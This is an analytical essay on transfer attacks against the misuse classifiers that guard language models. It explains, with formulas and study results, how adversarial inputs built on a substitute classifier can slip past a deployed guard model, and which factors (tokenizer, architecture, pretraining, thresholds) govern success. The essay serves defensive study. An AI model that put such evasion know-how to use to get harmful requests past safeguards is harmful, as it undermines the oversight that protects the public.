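# Transfer attacks on the misuse classifiers that guard language models: how much the defender's architecture matters

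## Misuse classifiers and the attacker who cannot query them

A misuse classifier is a model that screens requests to a deployed AI system, or its outputs, and flags or blocks the harmful ones. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these classifiers alongside the main model, mostly to keep it from helping with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Someone who wants to get a harmful request past a misuse classifier would do best with a copy of it, but outsiders seldom have one. They can instead find an altered input that fools another classifier and hope it also fools the real one. Security researchers call this a transfer attack and have studied it for more than a decade, first on image classifiers and later on text classifiers, malware detectors and the classifiers that guard language models. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks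 and Defences Competition*, put the share of inputs that carry over anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. One possible explanation for this range is architecture, meaning the type of network and the arrangement of its parts. If architecture explains most of the variation, a developer gains real protection by building a classifier unlike any the attacker has; otherwise, the protection has to come from something else.

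### From a score to a decision

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that put two guard models, which are misuse classifiers that are themselves language models, around a main language model. The input classifier reads the whole prompt, set inside a template that describes the task, and rates it before any answer goes out. As the main model writes, the output classifier scores after each token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete output is to be harmful, given the part written so far. The system stops the output once the score passes a fixed threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor built at the same company, which scores the output together with its prompt.

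A flagged request is not always refused. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on its Fable models check every request and everything else the model reads, such as files and search results. Most blocked requests go to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice of the switch.

The classifier outputs a score, and the system compares it with a threshold to decide what to do. A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measured this tradeoff on 970 prompts and found that the best threshold depends on what is being measured. A threshold of 0.60 gave the best F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) for sorting harmful prompts from harmless ones, but 0.74 was best for the final decisions of the whole system.

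False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be, because nearly all traffic is harmless. *ConformalGuard* (2026) calculates that an email filter sends 500 legitimate emails to human reviewers every day at a false-positive rate of 1% and 750 at 1.5%, which implies about 50,000 legitimate emails a day. The half-point increase gives reviewers 50% more legitimate emails to check, though it hardly shows in a laboratory test with equal numbers of good and bad emails.

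Developers and researchers therefore often set the threshold by first deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold at the score that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to a 0.1% flag rate on the same collection, and their finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system.

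Some classifiers do badly when the limit on false positives is this strict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. 99.8% of the model's scores were at zero or one, which left almost nowhere to set a threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

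Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company set the classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones would slip through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. An attacker working from a substitute classifier doesn't know how large this margin is, so an input that only just passes the substitute may still trigger the real classifier.

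### Target, substitute and adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the usual formal version. Take a classifier *f*, an input *x* that it classifies correctly, a change *δ* and a limit *ε* on the size of the change. The altered input *x′ = x + δ* is adversarial when

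*f(x′) ≠ f(x)*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The limit makes sense for images, where a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same to a person, but it fits other material less well. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing a single instruction can make a program crash or do something else, so an attacker who alters malware has to keep it working. Similarly, an altered request to a language model must still be useful to the main model, or the attacker gains nothing by fooling the classifier.

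The target is the classifier the attacker wants to fool. The substitute model, which many papers call the surrogate, is one the attacker controls and uses in the target's place. In a white-box attack, the attacker needs no substitute because he knows the target completely and can calculate how each change to the input affects its output. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers run white-box attacks as a worst case to compare other attacks against.

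Most attackers know something and not everything. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, split that knowledge into four parts:

- the training data, *D*;
- the feature set, *X*, meaning the form in which inputs enter the classifier (for images, the pixels);
- the learning algorithm, *f*, together with the objective that it minimises during training;
- the parameters, *w*, that the classifier has after training.

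A white-box attacker knows all of *(D, X, f, w)*, while the black-box attacker in Demontis and colleagues' experiments knows only *X*. He collects his own dataset *D̂*, ideally from the same source as the target's, picks a learning algorithm *f̂* and trains a substitute with parameters *ŵ*, where the hats mark stand-ins for the target's versions. In one experiment, on telling handwritten eights from nines, the researchers trained the target on 5,900 images and the substitute on 5,900 different ones, and never used the target to label the substitute's data.

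This scheme groups a neural network's architecture with the learning algorithm. An attacker can guess the architecture right and have the wrong training data, or the other way round, and the two mistakes may reduce his chance of success by very different amounts. Assuming that he knows the feature set is also generous when the target is a guard model. A guard model's equivalent of features includes the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model reads), the template around the prompt and the choice of which parts of a conversation to include. Developers do not always publish this information. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out some details of their system for security.

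### Three attackers called "black-box"

The four parts describe what the attacker knows beforehand, but not whether he can test attacks on the target. The term "black-box" is nearly useless here because it covers three different situations.

In one setting, the attacker sends the target nothing until the attack itself. Kurakin and colleagues call this "black box without probing". Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, call it "no interactive access" and rate it the hardest setting. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) calls this attacker "blind" and reserves "black-box" for one who can query, while Demontis and colleagues use "black-box" for the attacker who cannot.

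In another usage, the attacker submits an input, looks at the score or label returned, adjusts the input and tries again. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines "black-box evasion" with this attacker in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish further by what the attacker receives, calling an attack black-box if he receives only labels and gray-box if he receives scores.

The remaining case is the easiest to mistake for a query-free attack. The attacker queries the target, trains the substitute using the target's answers as labels, and then prepares the adversarial example on the substitute alone. The target may never have received the finished input before the attack, and papers classify the method as a transfer attack. But the substitute is already a partial copy of the target. Kurakin and colleagues write that this training reverse-engineers the target and systematically drives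 the two models towards high transfer. A success rate from such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker would do if he had to pick a substitute without any feedback.

A query-free transfer attack, then, is one that the attacker prepares on a substitute without sending any input to the target.

Many real attackers may be able to query the classifier. Anyone with an account can send requests to a public chatbot, and the Fable models give coarse feedback by notifying the user when a classifier fires. Anthropic bills for certain refusals that arrive before any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Attackers are more restricted in other settings. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author whose program will meet a detector on the victim's machine that he cannot test. Katzir and Elovici imagine a traveller who wants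 to get past an airport's face recognition, does not know which system the airport uses, and must succeed on the first attempt. An attacker could be similarly restricted against a classifier that reviews a chatbot's logs afterwards and returns nothing to the user. For the ordinary public chatbot, the query-free attacker is best treated as a limiting case, useful because it isolates what the substitute alone contributes.

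### What a transfer rate measures

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples fooling the substitute that also fool the target. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured it across 63 text classifiers in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. For each substitute model, they attacked 1,000 test texts, randomly drew 500 of the adversarial examples that fooled it, and ran those through the other models. The transfer rate excludes attempts that fail on the substitute, so it can be higher than the attacker's overall success rate. If 60% of attempts fool the substitute and half of those transfer, only 30% of all attempts fool the target.

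Comparing rates between targets brings a second difficulty, because some classifiers are easier to fool than others whatever the attacker does. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of each target with the same settings and different random starting values, attacked one copy and tested the results on the other. The outcome is the base transfer rate. Their own illustration has two targets, A and B, and a substitute, C:

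| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Base transfer rate | 90% | 60% |
| Transfer rate from substitute C | 70% | 50% |
| Shortfall from the base rate | 20 points | 10 points |

C is a better stand-in for B than for A. Using C instead of a true copy lowers the attacker's success rate by 10 points against B and by 20 points against A. Attacks built on C still succeed more often against A (70%) than against B (50%) because A is the weaker classifier.

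Subtraction is a rough correction, and it can disagree with division. Suppose one target has a base rate of 90% and a measured rate of 60%, and another has 40% and 20%. The second comes closer to its base rate by subtraction (20 points short against 30), but the first comes closer by division, because its measured rate is two thirds of its base rate and the second's is half. Neither method is wrong, but a claim that architecture lowers an attacker's success rate by some number of points should include the base rate, which many studies omit.

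A transfer rate also describes a set of examples, so an attacker cannot use it to predict with certainty whether any one of them will transfer. Katzir and Elovici tested how much better an attacker could predict this, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and tried all 100,000 on 100 target networks. The targets had the same architecture, training data and algorithm as the substitute, and differed only in their random starting values. For each example, they recorded the share of targets it fooled. That share varied little among examples made from the same image (a standard deviation of 0.02) but much more across the whole collection (0.18). A different choice of test images could therefore give a different transfer rate for the same pair of models.

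Katzir and Elovici conclude from this that people overrate the threat. Earlier studies had found that about 30 to 70% of examples transfer, and a spy or the traveller at the airport would turn down even an 80% chance of success. This is a good argument about attackers who get a single try and face serious consequences if they fail, but it is much weaker where failure matters little to the attacker. A developer who screens many requests still has to worry about the average transfer rate, since some senders will not mind being refused.

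### Five premises

Together, these definitions give an argument that we can test with measurements. An input that fools the substitute is likely to also fool the target and get the attacker what he wants if five things are true.

1. *Both classifiers rely on the same features.* If the substitute goes wrong over some pattern that plays no part in the target's score, the alteration does nothing to the target.

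2. *The altered input reaches the target in the form in which the attacker made it.* A template, a different tokenizer or other material from the conversation can all change what the target receives.

3. *Both classifiers answer the same question.* For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. They are meant to stop the first two and, because of the safety margin, also stop a large fraction of the third. A substitute trained to spot insults or threats draws its line somewhere else entirely.

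4. *The target has not changed in the relevant way since the attacker chose his substitute.* Three weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced a new classifier aimed at one reported way around its safeguards. In August it retrained the biology classifier on rewritten rules, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

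5. *Passing this one classifier is enough.* Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls, safety training of the main model and offline monitoring, and any of these may still stop a request that the classifier let through.

Architecture is not one of the five premises, but it affects some of them. It mainly affects the first, to the extent that networks of different design learn different features from the same data. It also affects the second to a lesser degree, because a change of model family often brings a change of tokenizer. The last three could fail even if the target and the substitute share an architecture, and all five could hold even if the target uses an architecture the attacker has never heard of.

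The premises can each hold to varying degrees, and no single one is strictly necessary. An input that exploits a quite different flaw in the substitute may still fool a weak target, while two networks that differ only in their random initialization can disagree about a particular example. Experimental design therefore matters a great deal, because an experiment that changes the architecture, tokenizer and training data all at once can show that the transfer rate fell, but not which change lowered it.

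## Why an attack on one classifier can work on another

An input that fools one classifier will fool another only if both react similarly to the alteration. Researchers have two main explanations for why they would. The geometric explanation compares the directions in which the two classifiers are most sensitive and gives a formula for how much a transferred attack changes the target classifier's output. The other explanation is that both classifiers have learned the same useful but easily disturbed patterns from their training data.

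### The linear approximation

A classifier's loss measures how wrong its output is for a given input. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the loss, while an attacker alters the input to raise it. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry for each input feature (for an image, each pixel), which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases. The vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

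Demontis and colleagues define the success of a transferred attack as the target's loss on the altered input. For an input that the classifier should flag, the loss is the classifier's score with the sign reversed, so the loss rises by as much as the score falls. The three-step derivation below uses *g* for the target's gradient at the original input, *ĝ* for the substitute's gradient there, and *ε*, as before, for the budget, which is the limit on the size of the change.

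1. *Treat the target's loss as a straight line.* For a small change *δ*, the loss rises by about *δ · g*. This is the change in each feature multiplied by the target's sensitivity to that feature, added up over all features.

2. *Insert the attacker's change.* The attacker doesn't know *g*, so he picks the change that is best against the substitute. Under the same approximation, that means going in the direction of *ĝ* as far as the budget allows: *δ̂ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖*.

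3. *Combine the two.* The target's loss rises by

*Δℓ = ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε × cos θ × ‖g‖*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two gradients.

The cosine is the gradient alignment, so the increase in the target's loss is the budget times the gradient alignment times the size of the target's gradient. Alignment is at most 1, so the increase is at most *ε‖g‖*, the increase a white-box attacker gets. The increase depends on the direction of the substitute's gradient but not on its length. This version measures the size of a change by straight-line distance. Other measures give similar results with a slightly different alignment term.

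Suppose the input has two features, the budget is 1 and the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The gradients of the two substitutes below also have length 5.

| Model the attacker prepares on | Its gradient | Alignment with the target | Increase in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | (3, 4) | 1 | 5 |
| Substitute A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| Substitute B | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

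For substitute A, the attacker's change is (0.8, 0.6), and the increase is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. For substitute B, the change is (0.8, −0.6), and the two effects on the target cancel out.

Now suppose the target's decision changes only when its loss has risen by 4.9. The white-box attack succeeds, but the attack from substitute A fails despite an alignment of 0.96. It would succeed with a budget of 1.03. An attack with much lower alignment can also succeed if the target's gradient is longer. With a gradient of length 10, an alignment of 0.5 would raise the loss by 5. A stricter threshold, such as the safety margin on Anthropic's Fable 5 classifiers, means the attacker must raise the loss further, even though neither model has changed.

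The formula also accounts for an odd finding in the older literature, recounted by Katzir and Elovici, that transfer rates change when the target and the substitute swap roles. Similarity between the two models doesn't easily explain this, since it is the same in both directions. Gradient alignment is also the same in both directions, but the formula includes the size of the target's gradient, which can change when the other model becomes the target.

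### Gradient size, alignment and variance

Demontis and colleagues turn this into three measures. The first two come straight from the formula.

*Gradient size* is the length of the target's gradient, and it measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack, whatever the substitute. It tends to grow with the classifier's complexity, or capacity to fit the training data closely. Regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a classifier simple, reduces gradient size. But gradient sizes are only comparable between classifiers trained with the same learning algorithm, so a neural network with smaller gradients than a linear classifier isn't necessarily safer.

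*Gradient alignment* describes a pair of models, and researchers can use it to compare substitutes of quite different kinds against one target.

*Variance of the loss* concerns the substitute and does not appear in the formula. Imagine training the substitute many times, each time on a fresh sample from the same source, and recording its loss *ℓ̂* at the same altered input. The measure is the variance of those values:

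*V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²*,

where *E* is the average over training sets. It matters because real attacks usually take many small steps up the substitute's loss surface. If that surface has bumps that come from one particular training sample, the attack may finish on a bump that the target doesn't have. Like gradient size, variance only supports comparisons within one learning algorithm.

### The test on handwritten digits

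The researchers tested all three measures in their experiment with handwritten eights and nines. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of six kinds of classifier: linear support vector machines, support vector machines with curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote). They attacked 1,000 test images and repeated the whole procedure on ten splits of the data.

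For every learning algorithm that the researchers could attack directly, the more complex version had larger gradients and made more errors under white-box attack, as the theory predicts. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable, which supports the warning about comparing different algorithms by gradient size.

They tested in two ways whether attacks transfer better when the two models' gradients are aligned. First, for each pair of models, they compared the change an attacker would make using the substitute with the change he would make using the target. The two changes were more alike when the gradients were better aligned. Second, they divided the target's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under the white-box attack, and this ratio also rose with alignment. Both correlations were statistically significant. Because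 they measured alignment on the unaltered images, before any attack, it can serve as a prediction of transfer. Substitutes whose loss varied more between training sets had lower average transfer rates.

The random forests are the most interesting case for architecture because a decision tree hardly resembles a neural network or a linear classifier. A tree also has no usable gradient, so the formula does not apply to it. Attacks from most of the other models fooled the forests anyway, even with small changes. The researchers found that some trees decided between eight and nine by checking whether a single pixel was very slightly above zero. Forests held up much better in their Android malware experiment, where the attack changed only a few features.

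This is good support for the theory, though on an easy problem with two classes, 784 pixels and networks of two small layers.

### Where the formula stops working

The derivation assumes that the attacker can change the input by small, continuous amounts, as with pixels. Swapping one word for another is a larger, discrete change, and the loss may curve a good deal over that distance. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can also hold for larger changes if the classifier is linear or its loss curves only slightly, but a large guard model may not meet either condition. The rule that a transferred attack can do no more damage than a white-box one also depends on the approximation. When the researchers studied attacks that tamper with training data, some transferred attacks did more damage than white-box ones, because a smoother substitute can lead the attacker to a better solution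 than the target's own rough loss surface does.

Attacks that go beyond the linear range can often transfer between large image classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The average alignment between any two networks was between 0.01 and 0.04, so their gradients were almost at right angles. Yet 61 to 95% of the adversarial images that fooled one network also fooled another. Random noise of about the same size did much less harm, and every network still classified at least 66% of the noisy images correctly.

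I think the high transfer rates fall outside the linear account's range rather than refute it. By the formula, an attacker with an alignment of 0.02 needs a change fifty times as large as a white-box attacker does. When Liu and colleagues used very small changes, for which the approximation is most trustworthy, at most 16% of the images transferred. The high rates came from changes more than ten times as large, and over such distances the loss is far from linear. As the researchers moved one image further along one network's gradient, another network's answer switched between wrong and right several times.

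The five networks did share the approximate position of their decision boundaries, the surfaces where the answer changes. Liu and colleagues plotted these for one photograph of an anemone fish and found that they lined up well. *TRS* (2021) helps to connect the two findings. It proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer that rises with gradient similarity but loosens as the models become less smooth. When the loss surface is rough, then, the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to the loss further away.

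The other limit is that nobody can calculate alignment without the target's gradient, which a query-free attacker doesn't have. The attacker can use the formula to understand why an attack worked, but not to predict whether one will. A developer can compute the target's gradients and compare them with those of any public model. Even then, average alignment is no better than a transfer rate at predicting whether a particular example will transfer. Katzir and Elovici point out that an adversarial example transfers exactly when the original and the altered input lie on opposite sides of one of the target's decision boundaries. Where training data is sparse, the position of that boundary depends largely on the random values training started from.

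### Shared but fragile features

The formula leaves open why two separately trained classifiers would be sensitive to the same changes at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace this to the training data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

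*E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0.

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change that the attacker may make:

*E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ*, for some *γ* > 0.

A fragile (or "non-robust") feature is useful for classification, but a tiny alteration to the input can reverse it. It might be a faint texture that occurs more often in pictures of cats than of dogs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use such a texture as readily as ears or a tail. Two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to learn the same textures, and an alteration that reverses them will fool both.

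The main evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They slightly altered ordinary pictures until a standard network assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled each picture with that class. To a person, the pictures looked unchanged and mislabelled. In a stricter version, they chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify ordinary pictures. A new network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. The new network can only have learned this from the alterations, so they must contain patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures.

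To connect this with transfer, the researchers trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with a ResNet-50 network. The architectures that learned more from the set, as measured by their accuracy on ordinary pictures, were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is what one would expect if shared fragile features cause transfer, although five architectures are a small sample.

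The feature account fits the linear one quite well. In Ilyas and colleagues' model, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of the features' gradients. Two classifiers that use the same features with similar weights will therefore have well-aligned gradients. Liu and colleagues' networks had poorly aligned gradients but still showed signs of common features. When an adversarial image fooled two of them, they gave the same wrong label in 13 to 40% of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels.

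### Objections to the shared-features account

Some critics questioned what the strange training set proves. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with randomly chosen wrong labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that the fixed-rule version rules this out, because its robust features point to the wrong label. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from unaltered pictures whose labels are all wrong, and argued that the original result is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that a model that learns this way is picking up the other model's features, which was their original claim. The reply is fair, but it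 means the experiment is more direct evidence of what one model can pass to another than of what two models would each learn independently.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others of the same design, then tried them on a newly trained network of that design. Only 0.8% transferred, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. A new network trained on these examples learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures and classified only 2.5% of them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the result because, under their account, examples without useful features shouldn't transfer. The experiment shows that the kind of flaw an attack exploits affects whether it transfers, even between networks that share an architecture and training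 data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) poses a more serious challenge. It tests whether fragile features remain useful when a network learns without labelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Li and colleagues trained networks by four methods on pictures that contained only fragile features, and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods kept 31% of the ordinary accuracy, compared with 79% in the same test with robust features. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one method of training. This narrows the original account more than it overturns it, because models may still share fragile features, but only if they learned in a similar way.

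*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) attributes vulnerability to the way a network stores features. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can exploit the fact that changing one disturbs others. On this view, the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. The researchers trained pairs of tiny networks that differed only in their random starting values, and varied how strongly the input features were correlated. When the features were unrelated, each network arranged them in its own way and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were strongly correlated throughout the data, the networks arranged them almost identically and 98% transferred. The architecture was the same in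 every case, so the difference came from the data alone. However, these were toy networks, and the researchers present overlap as one sufficient cause of vulnerability among several.

### What a change of architecture should do

In the linear formula, the target's architecture matters only through its effect on the gradient's length and its alignment with the substitute's, and a change of architecture can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose a developer replaces the target in the worked example with another type of network, and its alignment with substitute A falls from 0.96 to 0.6. If the gradient still has length 5, the attack now raises the loss by 3 instead of 4.8. But if the new network's gradient has length 10, the loss rises by 6, and the developer may be worse off. The increase needed to change the decision may also differ between the two networks. The linear account therefore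 gives no general reason to expect protection from an unfamiliar architecture.

The shared-features account predicts more firmly that much of the transfer should survive if the data, labels and training method stay the same, even if the architecture changes. But Engstrom and colleagues say that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the fragile features, in which case a target that can't learn them would escape attacks that rely on them. On Stevinson and colleagues' account, an architecture with more room to store features separately should also have less overlap to exploit. These accounts all concern attacks on the input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) treats attacks on internal representations separately, and finds that they fail to transfer where attacks on the input succeed.

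Li and colleagues come closest to testing the prediction directly. Adversarial examples transferred well among three different architectures all trained on labelled pictures. They transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both used the ResNet-50 architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found that training can matter more than architecture. Ordinary classifiers showed almost no similarity in which parts of the input they were most sensitive to. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples, a common defence, were consistently similar in this respect, even across architectures, and attacks transferred better among them. A developer who chooses an unusual architecture could therefore lose some of its benefit by also adopting a popular defence.

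Architecture still matters in some cases. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attack methods on classifiers that look for faked images. Transfer depended more on a shared backbone (the main network on which a detector is built) for one method, and more on shared pretraining and training data for the other. Attacks can evidently transfer well between two detectors with one method and poorly with another. The study did not measure gradients or representations, so any explanation for the difference is a guess.

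## How much architecture matters in text and image classifiers

To find out whether two classifiers rely on the same features because they share an architecture, researchers can change the architecture, hold everything else fixed and see how far the transfer rate falls. They have tried this on both text and images, but they do not all mean the same thing by "architecture". For a text classifier, the word can cover four parts of the design:

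- *Network type* is the way the model combines the parts of its input. A recurrent network reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward, a convolutional network looks at short stretches of text or small patches of an image, and a transformer compares each part with all the others.
- *The tokenizer* splits text into whole words, pieces of words or single characters.
- *Embeddings* are the vectors that stand for the tokens when they enter the network. They can start at random, or the developer can copy a public set.
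- *Size* is the number of layers or parameters.

Image researchers also use the word "backbone", sometimes for the design of the main network and sometimes for a particular trained network. The distinction matters because two classifiers of the same design may have learned everything separately, while two that start from the same trained network share much of what they learned.

### Sixty-three text classifiers

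Yuan and colleagues tested all four parts. Sixty of their 63 classifiers were small networks with one to six layers. Each was an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), an LSTM that reads in both directions, or a convolutional network. Each read words, characters or both, and those that read words used either random embeddings or one of three public sets. The other three classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are transformers that read pieces of words. These were pretrained, meaning they had learned from a large amount of general text before anyone trained them to classify.

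The researchers trained the classifiers on two datasets, AG News (news stories labeled by topic) and a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative. They used two attacks that replace words, a greedy algorithm called PWWS and a genetic algorithm called GA. To isolate the effect of one factor, they compared models that differed only in that factor. For example, when the target was a two-layer LSTM with random embeddings, they measured the effect of network type using substitutes of the other types that also had two layers and random embeddings.

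| What differs between substitute and target | AG News, PWWS | AG News, GA | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 0.286 | 0.030 | 0.285 | 0.049 |
| Network type | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.021 |
| Embeddings | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Size | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

Each number in Yuan and colleagues' table is the amount by which a substitute's transfer rate fell short of the base rate, which is the rate for a true copy of the target. They write that they subtracted the base rate from each measured rate, but that would give a negative number whenever a substitute did worse than a copy. All the numbers are positive, and they explain that smaller values are closer to the base rate, so the subtraction must run the other way. On AG News under PWWS, using a substitute with the wrong tokenizer lowered the transfer rate by an average of 28.6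 percentage points compared with a copy of the target, while using one of the wrong size lowered it by only 6.6.

The order of the four factors is the same in every column, but the effects almost vanish under GA, where the shortfalls on AG News run from 1.3 to 3.0 points. They could be this small because the examples transfer to a different model nearly as well as to a copy, or because they transfer badly even to a copy and so have little room to do worse. The shortfalls alone don't distinguish between these explanations, and the first would be much worse for a developer. In either case, no single number describes how much an attacker loses by using the wrong tokenizer, because the loss changed almost tenfold with the attack.

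The raw transfer rates, which Yuan and colleagues give for AG News under PWWS, show more of what is going on:

| Substitute | LSTM target | Convolutional target | BERT-family target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Between LSTMs and convolutional networks, the rates are about 10 points lower than within each type. The BERT family is more lopsided. Only 19.0% of the examples prepared on LSTMs fooled BERT-family models, but 35.7% of those prepared on BERT-family models fooled LSTMs. Part of this is simply that the BERT family is harder to fool. But comparing each rate with the rate within the target's own group doesn't remove the asymmetry, since the LSTM examples then fall 20.6 points short and the BERT examples 9.1. (This is only a rough correction, because the groups contain models with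 different tokenizers and sizes.)

The three BERT-family models differ from the rest in their tokenizer and pretraining as well as their transformer design, so their resistance cannot all be credited to the design. Yuan and colleagues name the tokenizer and the pretraining as probable reasons for it. Pretrained models generally resisted transferred attacks better, even when only their embeddings were pretrained. Within the BERT family, models pretrained on more data resisted attacks prepared on models pretrained on less.

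The researchers also looked at which words each model relied on. For one headline about HP's earnings, most models depended mainly on the same three words, while the BERT family and the character-based models relied on more of the text. The shared-features account would lead us to expect this, because an attack that works by altering a few decisive words will have less effect on a model that doesn't depend mainly on those words.

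Raw transfer rates were also clearly lower when the tokenizers differed. Attacks built on word-level models with random embeddings fooled other models of that kind 45.7% of the time, but fooled character-level models only 21.4% of the time. Mismatched embeddings sometimes didn't reduce the attacker's success. Attacks built on substitutes with GloVe, a public set of embeddings, fooled the random-embedding models 48.1% of the time, slightly more often than attacks built on other random-embedding models did.

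A tokenizer affects both the features a model can learn and the form in which it receives an altered input, so the tokenizer's effect, the largest in this study, bears on the second premise as well as the first. The models also predate today's guard models by several years, and most are tiny by current standards. Their task was to sort short texts by topic or mood, not to judge whether a request is harmful.

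### Image networks

Among image studies, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* comes closest to changing one factor at a time. Its 60 detectors combine six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. "Backbone" here means only the network's design, because pretraining is a separate factor. Like a misuse classifier, each detector scores its input and compares the score with a threshold, here to decide whether a picture is real or fake.

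The researchers prepared attacks on every detector with two algorithms, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, and tried the results on the other 59. They then compared pairs of detectors that shared a characteristic with pairs that didn't but were otherwise matched. The table gives the difference in the attack's success rate, in percentage points:

| What substitute and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
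| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Network type, but not backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The average success rate over all pairs was 7.2% with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT, so most of these differences are large. The exception is network type. If two detectors have different backbones, it makes only a small difference whether both are convolutional networks or one is a transformer. On these figures, a developer who replaces a convolutional network with a transformer would get most of the benefit from no longer sharing the attacker's exact backbone, and little from the change in network type. With CW-EOT, the developer would lose more protection by sharing the attacker's pretraining or training images than by sharing the backbone.

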